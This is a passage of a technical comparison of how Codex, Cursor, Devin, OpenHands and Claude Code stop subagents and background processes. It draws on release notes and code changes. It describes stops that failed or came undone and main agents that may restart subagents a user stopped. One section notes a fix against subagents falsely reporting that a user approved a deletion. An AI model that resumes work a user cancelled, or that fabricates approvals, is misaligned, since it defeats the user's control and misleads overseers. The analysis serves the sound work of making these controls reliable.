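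Codex does have one subagent that obeys the main task's cancellation token, the code reviewer started by the `/review` command. Traut, in *Fix /review interrupt and TUI exit wedges* (#18921), found that this subagent didn't check the token until it had finished starting up. An interrupt during startup could leave the terminal stuck while Codex went on building the session. Traut's fix makes the startup check the token as well. The user can't tell from the screen whether a running subagent is one that obeys the token.

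*Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0* (2026), a commentator's post, is the one piece of evidence against the design described above, and it is weak because the post doesn't trace the code. It states that when a user interrupts a parent turn, its subagents "receive their own SubagentStop events". That could mean that the interrupt stops the subagents, or that each subagent produces the event whenever it finishes, which is how the post defines SubagentStop elsewhere.

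A user can check whether an interrupt reaches a subagent by starting one on a slow task, pressing Esc in the main thread and opening the subagent with `/agent`. If new tool calls still appear there, the interrupt didn't reach the subagent.

In June, the default depth limit of 1 prevented subagents from starting their own subagents, so nested subagents were rare. OpenAI's September list of global subagent settings no longer includes `agents.max_depth`, which controlled this limit. If the current version allows deeper nesting, interrupting the main thread presumably leaves the nested subagents running too.

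### Tools for controlling a child

The main agent controls its children through a set of tools. *Codex Source Dive (III)* describes these:

| Tool | What it does |
| :- | :- |
| `spawn_agent` | Starts a child thread with a name, a task and none, some or all of the parent's history |
| `send_message` | Puts a message in the child's mailbox without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives the child more work and can start a new turn if it is idle |
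| `wait_agent` | Makes the main agent wait for a message or a change of status |
| `interrupt_agent` | Cancels the child's current turn |
| `list_agents` | Lists the known agents in the tree |

When a user types "stop the test subagent", the main agent can call `interrupt_agent`, and ordinary code then cancels the subagent's turn. If it calls `send_message` instead, the instruction only goes into the subagent's mailbox, so stopping also depends on the subagent reading it and complying.

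An interrupted subagent keeps its thread and history, so the main agent can give it a new task. An older tool, `send_input`, has an interrupt option that both stops the subagent's turn and then sends it new instructions. This suits a subagent that is searching the wrong folder, since what it has learned so far may still be useful.

Closing a child is more final than interrupting it and, unlike interrupting, cascades to the child's descendants. Bolin's test covers what he calls the legacy tools. The June list has no tool for closing threads, although OpenAI's September documentation still tells users to ask Codex to close finished ones. With the newer tools, the main agent may therefore have to interrupt each descendant separately. It could miss one, especially if a child starts another subagent in the meantime.

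The user can also interrupt a child directly, probably by opening its thread with `/agent` and pressing Esc or Ctrl+C there. OpenAI's developers plainly expect this, since one of their changes deals with what should happen after such an interrupt, and v0.106.0 included a fix to Ctrl+C for subagents, according to GitClear's *Codex*. With six subagents, the default limit in June, the user would have to repeat these steps for each one. As in Claude Code, it makes sense to interrupt the main thread first.

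### What the main agent learns after a stop

When a subagent finishes, Codex notifies its parent agent. If the user has interrupted the main turn by then, the main agent is no longer waiting, but the subagent and the mailbox that receives its result still exist. The result should therefore survive the interrupt, and the main agent can read it in a later turn.

It is less clear what starts that turn. Some Codex messages wait in the mailbox and others wake an idle agent, and *Codex Source Dive (III)* doesn't specify which kind a child's final report is. If the report waits, nothing happens until the user writes again, and the main agent then finds the results of the abandoned plan next to the new instructions. If the report wakes the main agent, Codex follows the third policy from the invented example, and the old job may resume while the user is away. Either way, as in Claude Code, the user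 has to tell the main agent that the plan is cancelled.

Codex handles the reverse case, where a subagent is interrupted while the main agent is still running, more deliberately. On the day of the general release, *feat: make interrupt state not final for multi-agents* (jif-oai, 2026, #13850, commit 3f266bcd68) gave subagents a separate, non-final "interrupted" status. The parent gets no notification, and a call waiting for the subagent doesn't return.

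jif-oai gives two reasons. If the user interrupts a subagent, the parent shouldn't immediately ask it to restart. And if the parent itself did the interrupting, it doesn't need a notification about it. The first reason addresses a real weakness of letting a model manage other agents, because a model with an unfinished plan will tend to treat a missing result as a problem to fix.

The drawback is that the main agent may wait for a result that isn't coming. Suppose the user asks for three reviews and interrupts the third subagent after the main agent has received the other two. The interrupt doesn't end the main agent's wait for the third review, so the session looks frozen to the user. They would have to interrupt the main turn as well, or open the third subagent and give it a task to finish.

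Withholding the notification also doesn't rule out a restart. It should prevent an instant one, but the main agent can still see the child's "interrupted" status by listing the agents, and can then probably use `followup_task` to start the child again, even ten minutes later. Claude Code would refuse such a message if the user had stopped the subagent with `x`.

Quitting the program isn't a dependable alternative. Codex saves the links between parents and children so that it can rebuild the tree when the user resumes a session. Since 10 November, the desktop app has automatically resumed local chats interrupted by a quit or crash if they were active in the past 24 hours. In late October, it still asked users to choose between "Resume" and "Keep paused". OpenAI's release note doesn't mention subagents, but a user who quits the app to stop a runaway job may find the main agent working on it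 again after reopening the app.

### Background terminals and /stop

Until spring 2026, pressing Esc or Ctrl+C in Codex also killed shell commands running in the background. friel-openai's change #14602 ended this, so an interrupt can leave a command running even while the main agent is waiting for its output.

Codex runs such commands through a tool called unified exec. The tool starts the command, waits a limited time for output and returns whatever output it has received to the model. If the command is still running, it becomes a background terminal, and the model can send it more input later. Development servers run this way, as do file watchers, which rerun a task whenever someone edits a file.

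friel-openai's argument is that losing these processes is "surprising" for people who use them. Someone who interrupts the agent to correct a misunderstanding usually still wants the server. There is also an asymmetry that favors the change. A user can still kill a process that survived the interrupt, but can't bring back one that died, along with whatever it had in memory.

Deleting the line that closed the processes was not enough, because Codex used to add a command to its list of background terminals only after the initial wait. If the user pressed Esc during that wait, Codex dropped its only reference to the process, which killed it. friel-openai changed the order so that Codex lists a running command before it starts to wait. An integration test, which doesn't run on Windows, starts a long-running process, interrupts the turn and checks that the process is still alive. It then sends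 the cleanup request and waits for the process to exit.

The new behavior is a disadvantage for a user who sees a command running in the wrong directory. Esc stops the model, but a command started through unified exec, such as a database migration, keeps running. In Claude Code, Esc also stops a command that the main agent is waiting for, so someone who switches between the two tools can easily expect the wrong behavior. Even an otherwise harmless leftover process can occupy the network port that the next server needs.

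Users can end background terminals with `/stop`, which friel-openai renamed from `/clean` (the old name still works). The line at the bottom of the screen counts the running terminals and mentions both `/stop` and `/ps`, which lists them. friel-openai also removed code that cleared this count after an interrupt. With that code, the screen would have shown no background terminals while several were running, which is the more harmful kind of stale status.

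`/stop` ends all background terminals in the thread, so a user who runs it to kill a runaway test also loses any development server running there. To end only one process, the user can ask the agent to do it or kill the process from another terminal window.

The name `/stop` is also misleading when subagents are running, because the command closes shells and doesn't stop agents. In a code comment, OpenAI describes the cleanup as limited to the background terminals "for this thread", so shells that belong to a subagent's thread should survive a `/stop` in the main one. In the invented example, a user who presses Esc and types `/stop` in the main thread would shut down the main agent's server, but B would still be editing files and C's tests would still be running in their own terminal.

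### The Interrupt hook

Codex added a hook for interrupts on 26 August 2026, in v0.150.0, about three months before Claude Code did. Until then, its Stop hook ran only when a turn ended normally, so session logs kept by scripts had gaps wherever the user had pressed Esc.

The details come mainly from three posts on an independent blog about Codex. OpenAI hadn't yet added the interrupt event to its reference page on 27 August, according to *Interrupt Hooks in Codex CLI v0.150.0*. *Codex CLI v0.150.0 & v0.151.0* (2026) explains, citing the underlying change (#40511), that Codex saves the transcript, runs the hook, and then reports the turn as aborted. The hook's script can therefore read what the agent had done up to that point.

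The earliest post says the script may run for 600 seconds by default, while the other two give a default of one second and a maximum of three. The shorter limits are more credible, because one of those two posts takes them from the change itself and the user is waiting for the prompt to return. A script that finishes within one second is within both limits.

The hook fires only for the main agent's turns. *Interrupt Hooks and Task @ Mentions in Codex CLI v0.150.0* lists what the script receives, including the session and turn IDs, the working directory and the transcript's location. The list doesn't include the running subagents. It also doesn't include who or what caused the interrupt, which Claude Code does provide. The hook can't block the interrupt or change its effect.

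The posts disagree on whether any hook reports that a subagent was interrupted. The first says SubagentStop fires whenever a subagent's turn ends, "normal or otherwise". The third says teams have no hook for cancelled subagents. OpenAI's hooks page from May lists both SubagentStop and Stop as events for single turns, and at that time Stop didn't fire after an interrupt. If SubagentStop has the same limitation, the third post is right. A team that needs a complete log should first test whether SubagentStop fires after an interrupt.

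The first post suggests using the hook to send a cancellation message to subtasks by name, and calls this experimental. Even if the message arrives, it only asks them to stop. The marker file described for Claude Code would be firmer, but it works in Codex only if the PreToolUse hook also runs for subagents. The user would have to delete the file before giving the main agent new work, and any subagent still active could then continue too.

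One of the suggested scripts is risky if subagents keep running. When the user interrupts, it uses Git to set aside all uncommitted changes so that the next session can pick them up. If subagents share the project folder, their half-finished edits would disappear. They might then make the same changes again, or build on files that have reverted to an earlier state. The script would be safe only after the user has stopped every subagent that edits the project.

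## What Cursor, Devin and OpenHands document

According to their documentation, interrupts in Cursor and Devin affect more agents than they seem to in Claude Code or Codex. In Cursor, stopping the main agent also stops its subagents. In the command-line version of Cognition's Devin, an interrupt only suspends the subagents, and they continue when the user sends the next message. This is a fourth policy, in addition to the three in the invented example.

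Cursor states its rule in one line of a list of fixes, while Cognition's documentation for Devin has separate passages on interrupting a turn and cancelling a subagent.

| Question | Cursor | Devin's command-line tool |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1. Foreground subagents | They stop with the main agent (stated) | Ctrl+C or a double Esc cancels the one that is running (stated) |
| 2. Background subagents | They stop with the main agent (stated, but unclear for the terminal) | They are on hold until the user's next message (stated) |
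| 3. Subagents of subagents | They probably stop too (inferred) | Unknown; nesting is off by default |
| 4. Shell processes | Commands in the background can survive (stated for some cases) | Background commands keep running; cancelling a command also ends its child processes (stated) |
| 5. Late results | A finished background task can prompt a follow-up (stated in general, but not for the case after a stop) | None while the subagents are on hold (inferred) |
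| 6. Restart without the user | Unknown for a subagent that the user stopped | Subagents on hold need a user message (stated); unknown for cancelled ones |

### Cursor's one-line rule

Cursor's *Subagents* (version of 30 November 2026) describes foreground and background subagents. A subagent always runs in the background if its definition file contains `is_background: true`. The page explains how to start, resume and isolate subagents, but not how to stop them, and it doesn't mention Esc or the Stop button.

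According to Cursor's notes for version 2.5, *Plugins, Sandbox Access Controls, and Async Subagents*, "Stopping the parent agent will always stop the child subagents." Before that version, the main agent had to wait for every subagent. Version 2.5 introduced background subagents and let subagents start subagents of their own.

Cursor's rule most likely covers background subagents. A stop would normally cancel foreground subagents, so the word "always" would add little if the rule covered only those. The line is also listed among the bug fixes, which suggests that some subagents used to keep running after a stop. But Cursor has released many versions since 2.5, so users who depend on the rule may want to test it.

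Under this rule, pressing Stop at minute 2 of the invented example would halt A, B and C and save the 80,000 tokens. In the second story, where B and C have done an hour of wanted work, the same rule would lose that work unless they can resume. Cursor has most of what resuming requires. Its background subagents save their state as they run, and each has an ID that the main agent can use to resume it with its context intact. Cursor documents this for subagents that have completed, and a later release note mentions resuming failed ones. Cursor doesn't mention resuming subagents that the user stopped, so it is unclear whether the hour of work would be lost.

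Cursor allows two layers of subagents, one fewer than Claude Code's default. The main agent's subagents can start their own subagents, but those can't start any. One press of Stop should stop both layers if stopping a parent always stops its children and a subagent counts as the parent of those it starts, but Cursor doesn't document this.

By default, Cursor's subagents work in the same copy of the project as the main agent, so a stop can leave half-finished changes among the user's files. The user can instead ask for each subagent to work in its own copy, on its own branch, where its changes stay until the main agent merges them. A badly timed stop then does much less harm, because the user can ignore the branch.

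### Stop All and /multitask

The Cursor editor has a "Stop All" button and a stop button for each subagent. Cursor doesn't seem to document either button, so the evidence here is a user's complaint on its forum, *Zombie "Working" subagent tasks cannot be stopped or dismissed*. It is therefore unclear whether Stop All also ends the main agent's turn, and whether the main agent can restart a subagent that the user stopped individually.

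These buttons have mattered more since version 3.2, which added the `/multitask` command. According to Cursor's *Multitask, Worktrees, and Multi-root Workspaces*, the command runs the user's requests in background subagents instead of queuing them, and splits large tasks among several subagents. If messages are already queued, the user can ask Cursor to start on them without waiting for the current run to finish.

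Stopping the current turn interrupts one request when requests are queued, but `/multitask` can run several unrelated requests as subagents of the same main agent. If the rule from version 2.5 applies here, stopping that agent ends all of them, including, for example, a documentation update unrelated to the mistake the user noticed. The individual stop buttons would be the better choice, provided the user can tell which subagent is doing what. Some requests may still be waiting in the queue, because selecting Multitask doesn't turn every new message into a parallel task, according to a reply in *Multitask and queue messages conflict*.

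### Cloud subagents

In Cursor's desktop app, typing `/in-cloud` sends the next task to a subagent with its own virtual machine and branch. Cursor says this subagent runs in the background while the main agent continues locally or in the cloud. The `/autopilot` command assigns a cloud subagent to prepare a pull request for merging.

Cursor doesn't specify whether stopping a local main agent also stops its cloud subagents. Read literally, "always" includes them, but Cursor wrote that line before it introduced cloud subagents. The stop would have to be sent over the network to another machine. Cursor also promotes cloud agents as a way to keep work running after the user closes the laptop, so a designer could reasonably decide that they should keep running after a local stop.

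If cloud subagents do keep running after an interrupt, they can't overwrite a file that the user is repairing by hand, unlike local background subagents, because they work on a separate branch. They do keep using tokens, and one that maintains a pull request can keep making changes that colleagues can see.

By 5 December, this page had the banner "Cursor is now Grok Build", so users may see the same features under the new name.

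### One Enter or two in Cursor's terminal tool

The rule from version 2.5 probably described the editor at first. In the terminal version of 30 March 2026, the main agent still had to wait for background subagents, according to a reply in *Does cursor acp support subagent run in background?*.

The terminal tool has since changed how it handles a message typed during a turn. In the 29 June version, according to Cursor's *CLI Changelog* (2026), the message went into a queue, and pressing Enter again on an empty prompt stopped the turn and sent the message immediately. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) dates the next change to 11 August. Since then, the first Enter has steered the running turn by adding the message to it "at a safe boundary", in Cursor's words, and only a second Enter interrupts the turn.

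Cursor doesn't define "safe boundary", but it is presumably a point between two steps, such as after a tool call returns. If a user types "Stop, wrong directory" and presses Enter once, the message is therefore only a request to stop, and the model may not read it until the command has finished. Pressing Enter again interrupts the run but also delivers the message, so the main agent immediately starts working again. Ctrl+C cancels the run without sending anything.

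The choice of key may also decide what happens to a running command. Since 7 May, stopping a turn has preserved the partial output of unfinished shell commands. A follow-up message moves running tools to the background "instead of killing them", which suggests that a plain stop kills the command. Someone who sees a database migration running in the wrong directory should probably press Ctrl+C before typing the correction.

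It is unclear whether "running tools" includes foreground subagents, which the main agent also starts through a tool call. If it does, a follow-up message would move a subagent to the background and let it continue, while a plain stop would end it.

Terminal users can also end tasks one at a time, using a kill shortcut that Cursor added to its list of background tasks on 9 June. Since 22 June, its jobs list has also shown subagents and shell commands running in the foreground. Cursor's release notes for the terminal don't mention a stop-all command.

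### Runs without a user, and what comes back

The August release also changed runs that handle a single prompt or have no user present, which now wait for their subagents and include the results before exiting. A script that asks Cursor for three reviews should therefore get all three, but one slow subagent can delay the whole script. With nobody there to press a key, the obvious way to stop the run is to end the process from outside. Cursor doesn't explain what that does to the subagents.

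In the same release, Cursor restored follow-ups for finished background tasks, whether or not a user is present. This is the closest Cursor comes to answering the fifth question. If a stop has ended every subagent, none can deliver a late result, but a shell command that kept running in the background might still finish and prompt the main agent to respond.

The rules are clearer for code editors that connect to Cursor's terminal tool through the Agent Client Protocol. According to an undated entry from between August and November, a prompt now stays open until its background subagents finish, and their results arrive in the same turn. Cancelling the prompt stops the subagents. The session therefore no longer looks idle while subagents are working, and the user always has a turn to cancel. This applies only if the editor declares that it supports subagents.

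These editors handle background shells differently. The agent can start a command and watch its output for a pattern. If the user cancels the prompt, Cursor stops watching but leaves the command running, so the user may have to stop the agents and the shell separately.

If the user stops one subagent while the main agent is waiting for it, recent versions of Cursor report a failure to the main agent. Earlier versions treated the subagent as finished. Reporting a failure avoids an endless wait, but it gives the main agent a reason to try again, and *Subagents* lists retrying and resuming among the main agent's options after an error. Codex doesn't tell the main agent about the stop, so that it doesn't immediately ask for a restart. Cursor documents nothing like Claude Code's refusal to resume a subagent that the user stopped, so here too the user should tell the main agent that the task is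 no longer wanted.

Two other Cursor features can keep work going. With `/goal`, which Cursor was still rolling out in August, the agent continues toward an objective even when the session would otherwise be idle. Ctrl+C pauses the goal. A persistent session keeps its agents running after the user disconnects with `/detach`, and `agent persist stop` ends the session. Background tasks may also still be running after an ordinary exit, because since 6 July Cursor has returned the user to the shell without waiting for them to stop.

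### Devin puts subagents on hold

In Devin's documentation (version of 1 December 2026), interrupting a turn and cancelling a subagent are separate actions. When the user interrupts the turn, running subagents "park with their state intact" and resume on the next message. Cognition's reason is that users who interrupt to redirect the main agent shouldn't lose work in progress.

This works well in the second story from the invented example. The user interrupts a useless answer, and B and C pause with their hour of work intact. They resume when the user sends the next message, so they lose only the time it takes to type it.

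In the first story, it only postpones the problem. B and C stop using tokens and editing files at minute 2, which gives the user time to think. But if the user then writes "The plan was wrong, start over", that message also resumes them. Cognition doesn't mention any check on whether the message makes their tasks obsolete. Unless the main agent intervenes, they can still use the remaining 80,000 tokens and make the unwanted edits. The user can avoid this by cancelling both before writing anything.

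To cancel subagents, the user opens the subagent panel and presses x on each one. Cognition documents no command that cancels them all. For a foreground subagent, the user can also press Ctrl+C with an empty prompt, or Esc twice. These keys also interrupt a turn, and the documentation doesn't explain how the two effects interact. On the most natural reading, the keys cancel the foreground subagent and put the background ones on hold. They may instead cancel only the foreground subagent and let the main agent continue without its result.

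In Devin, if there is text in the prompt, the first Ctrl+C only clears it, so a user who has begun to type "stop" has to press Ctrl+C twice. Users can change most of Devin's shortcuts, but Devin's *Keyboard Shortcuts* notes that they can't remove Ctrl+C.

Ctrl+B moves a foreground subagent to the background and lets the main agent continue. The main agent's call to the subagent returns at that point, so the subagent's result no longer feeds into the main agent's current work. The user gets a notification when the subagent finishes. If the main agent needs a list of affected files from the subagent before it can edit them, pressing Ctrl+B may make it continue without the list. Pressing f in the panel brings a background subagent back to the foreground, but Cognition doesn't say whether its result then feeds into the main agent's current work again.

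In Devin, a subagent that was cancelled, failed or completed can resume where it left off. It then always runs in the foreground, where the user can approve tool calls that Devin had denied in the background. Cognition describes the user asking the main agent to resume a subagent, but doesn't rule out the main agent doing so on its own. Cancelling a subagent in Devin may therefore be less final than pressing x in Claude Code.

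As a more drastic measure, the user can set `subagents_enabled` to false, which removes the main agent's tools for starting and reading subagents. The change applies to sessions already running. It should prevent new subagents, but the documentation doesn't cover what happens to those already running.

Devin's subagents can't start their own subagents unless a custom definition allows it, so most users won't face the third question. In April, Devin still allowed three levels of subagents by default.

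### Shell commands in Devin

According to Devin's *Changelog (Stable)* (2026), cancelling a shell command on macOS or Linux has sent a termination signal to the command's whole process group since version 3000.5.20 of 21 August. A program can respond to this signal by saving its work and closing files. If anything is still running after five seconds, Devin sends a second signal that programs can't ignore. On Windows, cancelling a command ends its whole process tree. Both methods should prevent leftover processes.

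They apply only to commands that Devin cancels. According to the same release notes, some background shells continue to show output after an interrupt, so the interrupt doesn't end them.

Cognition doesn't explain what happens to a command when the subagent that started it goes on hold. Suppose subagent C is eight minutes into a ten-minute test run. If the command continues, C can read the results when it resumes, but the tests may meanwhile change a database that the user is inspecting. If the command stops, C has to run the tests again, so the hold doesn't keep its state fully intact.

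### How Devin's rule changed

Devin's current rule is recent, and Devin's release notes (2026) show several changes of course in under five months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
| :- | :- |
| 8 May | Cancelling a session also stops its subagents, which used to continue in the background |
| 29 July | Interrupting the agent puts subagents on hold until the next message |
| 10 August | Interrupting with Esc takes two presses within three seconds; Ctrl+C still takes one |
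| 10 September | A turn stays active while a background subagent is running, so the usual keys can interrupt it |
| 21 September | Interrupting puts subagents on hold "rather than killing them", with one exception |

The last entry implies that interrupts had started killing subagents again sometime after 29 July. The 10 September change may have caused this, since it made background subagents part of a turn that the user could cancel. As an exception, an interrupt still ends a running "sidekick" in Fusion, a feature Cognition introduced that same day.

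These reversals make general advice about Devin hard to use without a version number. Someone who learned in May that cancelling stops the subagents could be surprised in December when the cancelled subagents resume.

### Pause and interrupt in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has separate pause and interrupt operations, which other tools tend not to distinguish clearly. A pause lets the current model call finish before the agent stops, while an interrupt cancels the call as it runs.

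If the model is ten seconds into a one-minute reply, a pause takes effect 50 seconds later. At 10,000 tokens a minute, each agent generates about 8,300 more tokens in that time. The conversation then ends with a complete reply, which makes it easy to resume. An interrupt takes effect at once but leaves a fragment that the program has to discard or mark as incomplete. With a pause, if the finished reply requests a tool call, the pause could take effect before or after that call runs. A user who pauses to stop the agent from deleting files needs it to take effect before the call.

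Both definitions concern a single agent's model call, so it's unclear whether either OpenHands operation affects subagents. Users can test this by starting a slow subagent and trying each operation in turn. It's also unclear which release first included the interrupt.

From 14 October, Devin treated a message typed during a turn somewhat like a pause. The model received the message at its next step, and Devin cancelled nothing. Since 22 October, a new message has interrupted Devin immediately, although long-running terminal commands keep their progress. That day's release notes list sending a message as one way to interrupt a turn, along with pressing Ctrl+C or double Esc. If the usual rule applies, an interrupt puts the subagents on hold until the user's next message. Because the interrupting message is also that next message, the subagents would resume at once. A user who types "stop everything"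 would then have to rely on the main agent to stop the subagents.

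## Interrupt faults recorded in release notes

Documentation describes how a vendor wants an interrupt to work, while release notes also record how it failed. A vendor has little reason to invent a line that begins with "Fixed", so such a line is good evidence that the fault existed. Readers can't easily judge how serious the fault was, because most entries are one sentence long and Anthropic rarely gives the cause, the number of affected users or the date when the fault first appeared. The notes also leave out faults that Anthropic hasn't found or fixed, some of which appear in users' complaints.

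Claude Code has the most detailed notes. These are the main entries from 2026 about stopping agents and what they leave behind:

| Kind of fault | Release | What went wrong |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Signal ignored | v2.1.49, February | Esc and Ctrl+C did nothing if background agents were running and the main agent was idle |
| Signal lost | v2.1.162, 3 June | An Esc at the very start of a turn had no effect in SDK sessions |
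| Signal lost | v2.1.335, 3 December | `claude stop` sometimes did nothing right after the background service died |
| Stop undone | v2.1.191, 24 June | Background agents came back after the user stopped them |
| Stop undone | v2.1.199, 2 July | An agent's restart could cancel out `claude stop` |
| Stop undone | v2.1.200, 3 July | A turn cancelled with Esc ran again |
| Stop undone | v2.1.335, 3 December | A reply stopped at a permission prompt ran again after a restart |
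| Target missed | After v2.1.153, before 2 June | The Stop button in code editors left a background subagent running |
| Remains left behind | v2.1.187, 23 June | Killed agents left locks on their copies of the project |
| Remains left behind | 14 October | Background commands could survive an exit in fullscreen mode |
| Wrong report | v2.1.187, 23 June | Notices didn't correctly identify who had stopped an agent |
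| Wrong report | v2.1.205, 8 July | Resumed agents still showed as failed or completed |

The causes suggested below are mostly inferences from how such programs usually work.

### Keys that did nothing

Before v2.1.49, Claude Code silently ignored Esc and Ctrl+C if background agents were running while the main agent was idle, according to NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.49*, a copy of Anthropic's release notes. The keys probably acted only on the main agent's turn, so they had nothing to interrupt when it was idle. The subagents kept running, and the user couldn't tell whether the program had received the key press.

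NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.162* includes a fix for interrupts sent at the very start of a turn. Claude Code dropped these interrupts in sessions that another program controlled through the Agent SDK or a stream of JSON messages, and the turn continued without the usual "Interrupted" feedback.

After a harness accepts a message, it takes a moment to set up whatever can cancel the turn, such as a cancellation token. If an interrupt arrives in that gap, the code may discard it because there is nothing to cancel yet, and the turn then starts anyway. The gap may last only a fraction of a second, but people often notice a mistake just as they press Enter. Developers can prevent this by creating the token before the harness accepts the message, or by storing an early interrupt and applying it once the turn begins. A company that builds its own Stop button on the SDK can also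 wait for confirmation of the interrupt and resend it if none arrives.

The command `claude stop` ends a background session from the command line. Until v2.1.335, it sometimes exited "with no output and no effect" right after the background service had died, according to Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*. The service runs these sessions, so the command presumably had nothing to pass the request to.

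### Stops that came undone

Claude Code restarts background agents that die unexpectedly. On 29 June, Anthropic extended this to agents killed by a restart of the background service, which now resume where they left off when the user next opens the list of agents. This protects long jobs, but it conflicts with stopping, because the process is gone whether the agent crashed or the user stopped it. The service can distinguish the two cases only if the stop leaves a record and the restart code checks it.

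Three days later, in v2.1.199, Anthropic fixed a case in which a restart silently undid `claude stop`. It describes this as a race, meaning that the outcome depended on which of two operations finished first. The likely sequence was:

1. An agent crashes or stalls, and the service begins to launch a replacement.
2. The user runs `claude stop`, which acts on the old agent.
3. The replacement finishes starting and continues the task.

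Since the fix, the restart "honors the stop". The timing suggests that the new recovery feature made this race more common, but it can't have been the only cause. On 24 June, before that feature existed, Anthropic fixed background agents "resurrecting after being stopped" and made a stop from the tasks panel permanent.

NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200* describes a slightly different fault, in which a background session that stalled and restarted could rerun a turn that the user had cancelled with Esc. Restarting the session was correct, since the user had cancelled only the turn and still wanted the session, but the cancelled turn should not have run again. The session's saved history probably didn't record the cancellation. Codex had the same weakness until its developers added the hidden message about aborted turns.

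So a lasting stop needs two records, one to prevent the agent from restarting and one to prevent the turn from repeating. The second is easy to overlook, and leaving it out can be more dangerous. If the cancelled turn was running a database migration, repeating it may apply the same changes twice, possibly after the user has left.

Five months later, Anthropic fixed a similar fault in v2.1.335. When a user stopped a reply at a permission prompt in a cloud or remotely controlled session, the reply ran again after the session restarted. The damage was probably limited, because the repeated reply should have reached the same prompt and asked for permission again. Four entries of this kind between June and December suggest that Anthropic has been fixing restart paths one at a time, and others may still have the fault.

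Users also lose work when agents stop by mistake, so restarting less often would not be a simple fix. In v2.1.199, Anthropic fixed a Linux service that killed itself and every running agent about every 50 seconds after an unclean shutdown damaged one of its records. In v2.1.200, it fixed background sessions that silently stopped mid-turn after the computer had been asleep.

### From fault to intended behavior

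In the weeks before June, Anthropic fixed Claude Code's Stop button in code editors. The button had not stopped background subagents, according to *Compare Versions*, a page that reproduces the tool's release notes. It probably cancelled only the main agent's turn and its pending calls, which don't include a background subagent.

On 30 September, Anthropic changed Stop and Escape in VS Code "to end only the current turn". Background agents now keep running, a behavior that Anthropic had fixed as a fault four months earlier. The user can stop them one by one from the agent map, a view of the session's subagents that Anthropic added on 11 September.

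The September note is also the most direct evidence on what Esc does to background subagents. It states the effect outright for VS Code, whereas readers have to infer it from Anthropic's documentation for the terminal. The terminal could in principle behave differently, but Anthropic has been bringing the two closer together. On 16 October, it made VS Code run all of the main conversation's subagents in the background "as the terminal does". Since then, clicking Stop in VS Code under the default settings should not end any subagents.

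Anthropic gives no reason for the reversal. The most likely one is that background subagents had become the default on 1 July. Under the old rule, a user who interrupted only to correct the main agent would have lost the work of every subagent. The agent map also now gave users another way to stop subagents.

Other keys became less destructive at about the same time. On 23 September, six days after introducing Ctrl+Enter, Anthropic changed it so that it no longer always cancelled the turn. A week later, Anthropic also made it move a skill's shell commands to the background instead of ending them.

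Ctrl+C changed in a similar way for `/loop`, a command that repeats a prompt at intervals and so can start turns while the user is away. Since v2.1.113 in April, pressing Esc has cancelled the next scheduled run, according to Anthropic. Since 8 October, Ctrl+C has left that run scheduled when the user is connected to an idle background session. Pressing Ctrl+C twice in such a session disconnects the terminal but the loop continues, so the user has to press Esc to end it.

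By contrast, at least one change made Claude Code stop a turn that it used to finish. The turn could start after a user pressed the left arrow key to move a session to the background but before the move was complete. Since 9 October, such a turn has stopped "instead of finishing out of sight".

### What stopped agents leave behind

An agent that stops abruptly can't clean up after itself, so code outside the agent has to do it. In Claude Code, a subagent can work in a Git worktree, a second copy of the project's files linked to the same repository. Git keeps an entry for each worktree, and a lock on that entry prevents anyone from removing the copy by accident. Until v2.1.187, killed agents left these locked entries behind, a minor fault that Anthropic fixed by having Claude Code clear them automatically.

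Since 14 October, Claude Code has sent background commands a stop request when the user exits, and killed any still running 1.5 seconds later. Before that, they could keep running after an exit from fullscreen mode. The short limit makes leftover processes less likely but gives programs little time to save their work. For example, a test database that needs three seconds to write its data to disk would not finish. Devin allows five seconds when it cancels a command.

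The December release fixed a related fault in VS Code on Windows. Most background tasks, such as development servers, had kept running after the user closed the chat they belonged to or reloaded the window between turns.

A time limit would end processes that every stop has missed, but Anthropic changed its approach to time limits three times within a month. On 3 September, it removed a one-hour limit on background commands started by subagents. On 29 September, it introduced a limit on background commands in general, set to 30 minutes by default. On 2 October, it restricted that limit to sessions that run unattended, such as scripts and cloud sessions. Developers often want a server to run all day, so any limit short enough to end forgotten processes will also end some that are still in use.

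### Stops reported wrongly

In v2.1.187, Anthropic also fixed notices that didn't correctly identify who had stopped an agent. It replaced "came to rest" with "finished" or "stopped", because the old wording was used both for agents that had completed their task and for agents that someone had halted halfway.

If the main agent reads such a notice, it may act on the mistake. Suppose the user stops subagent B because they no longer want its task done, but the notice attributes the stop to the system. The main agent may assume a technical failure and start a new subagent with the same task. Claude Code doesn't allow B to be resumed, but that wouldn't prevent the main agent from starting a new subagent. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the faulty notices went to the model, the user or both.

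Two weeks later, v2.1.205 corrected both kinds of stale status. Agents that had resumed after a message still appeared as failed or completed, so a user checking for leftover work could overlook them. In the panels for controlling a session from a phone or browser, finished tasks still appeared as running. Anthropic fixed the second fault by sending these panels the full state of all tasks whenever a task joins or leaves the list, so a panel that missed an update is corrected at the next change.

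The same release added a statement to background notifications that no human input has occurred. Anthropic says this is meant to stop the model from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals", such as a subagent's false report that the user has approved a deletion.

### How the stop-all keys changed

Claude Code's stop-all command has had at least three forms:

| Date in 2026 | Keys |
| :- | :- |
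| February, v2.1.49 | Esc or Ctrl+C twice within three seconds |
| By 25 February, v2.1.53 | Ctrl+F |
| By 30 May | Ctrl+X Ctrl+K, and again within three seconds to confirm |

The first form came with the fix for ignored keys. A single press had done nothing, so Anthropic made a double press kill all background agents. This is easy to discover, since people tend to press a key again when it seems not to work, but it is also easy to trigger by accident. In later versions, pressing Esc twice also opens the rewind menu, and pressing Ctrl+C twice can also quit the program.

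Ctrl+F also conflicts with a shortcut in Bash and many other command lines, where it moves the cursor forward by one character. Anthropic's notes don't give a reason for dropping it, but they show that Anthropic was making the prompt behave more like a shell that spring. In v2.1.113, for example, Ctrl+A and Ctrl+E began moving the cursor to the start and end of the current line. A user who pressed Ctrl+F out of habit to move the cursor could have killed every agent. A two-part sequence that the user has to repeat is much harder to press by mistake, though also harder to remember in a hurry.

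Anthropic's notes for 10 to 18 April don't mention that last change, so it probably came earlier or later in the spring. By 2 October, Ctrl+F in the list of agents searched for a session by name, so someone who still presses it there to stop all agents will open a search while the agents keep working.

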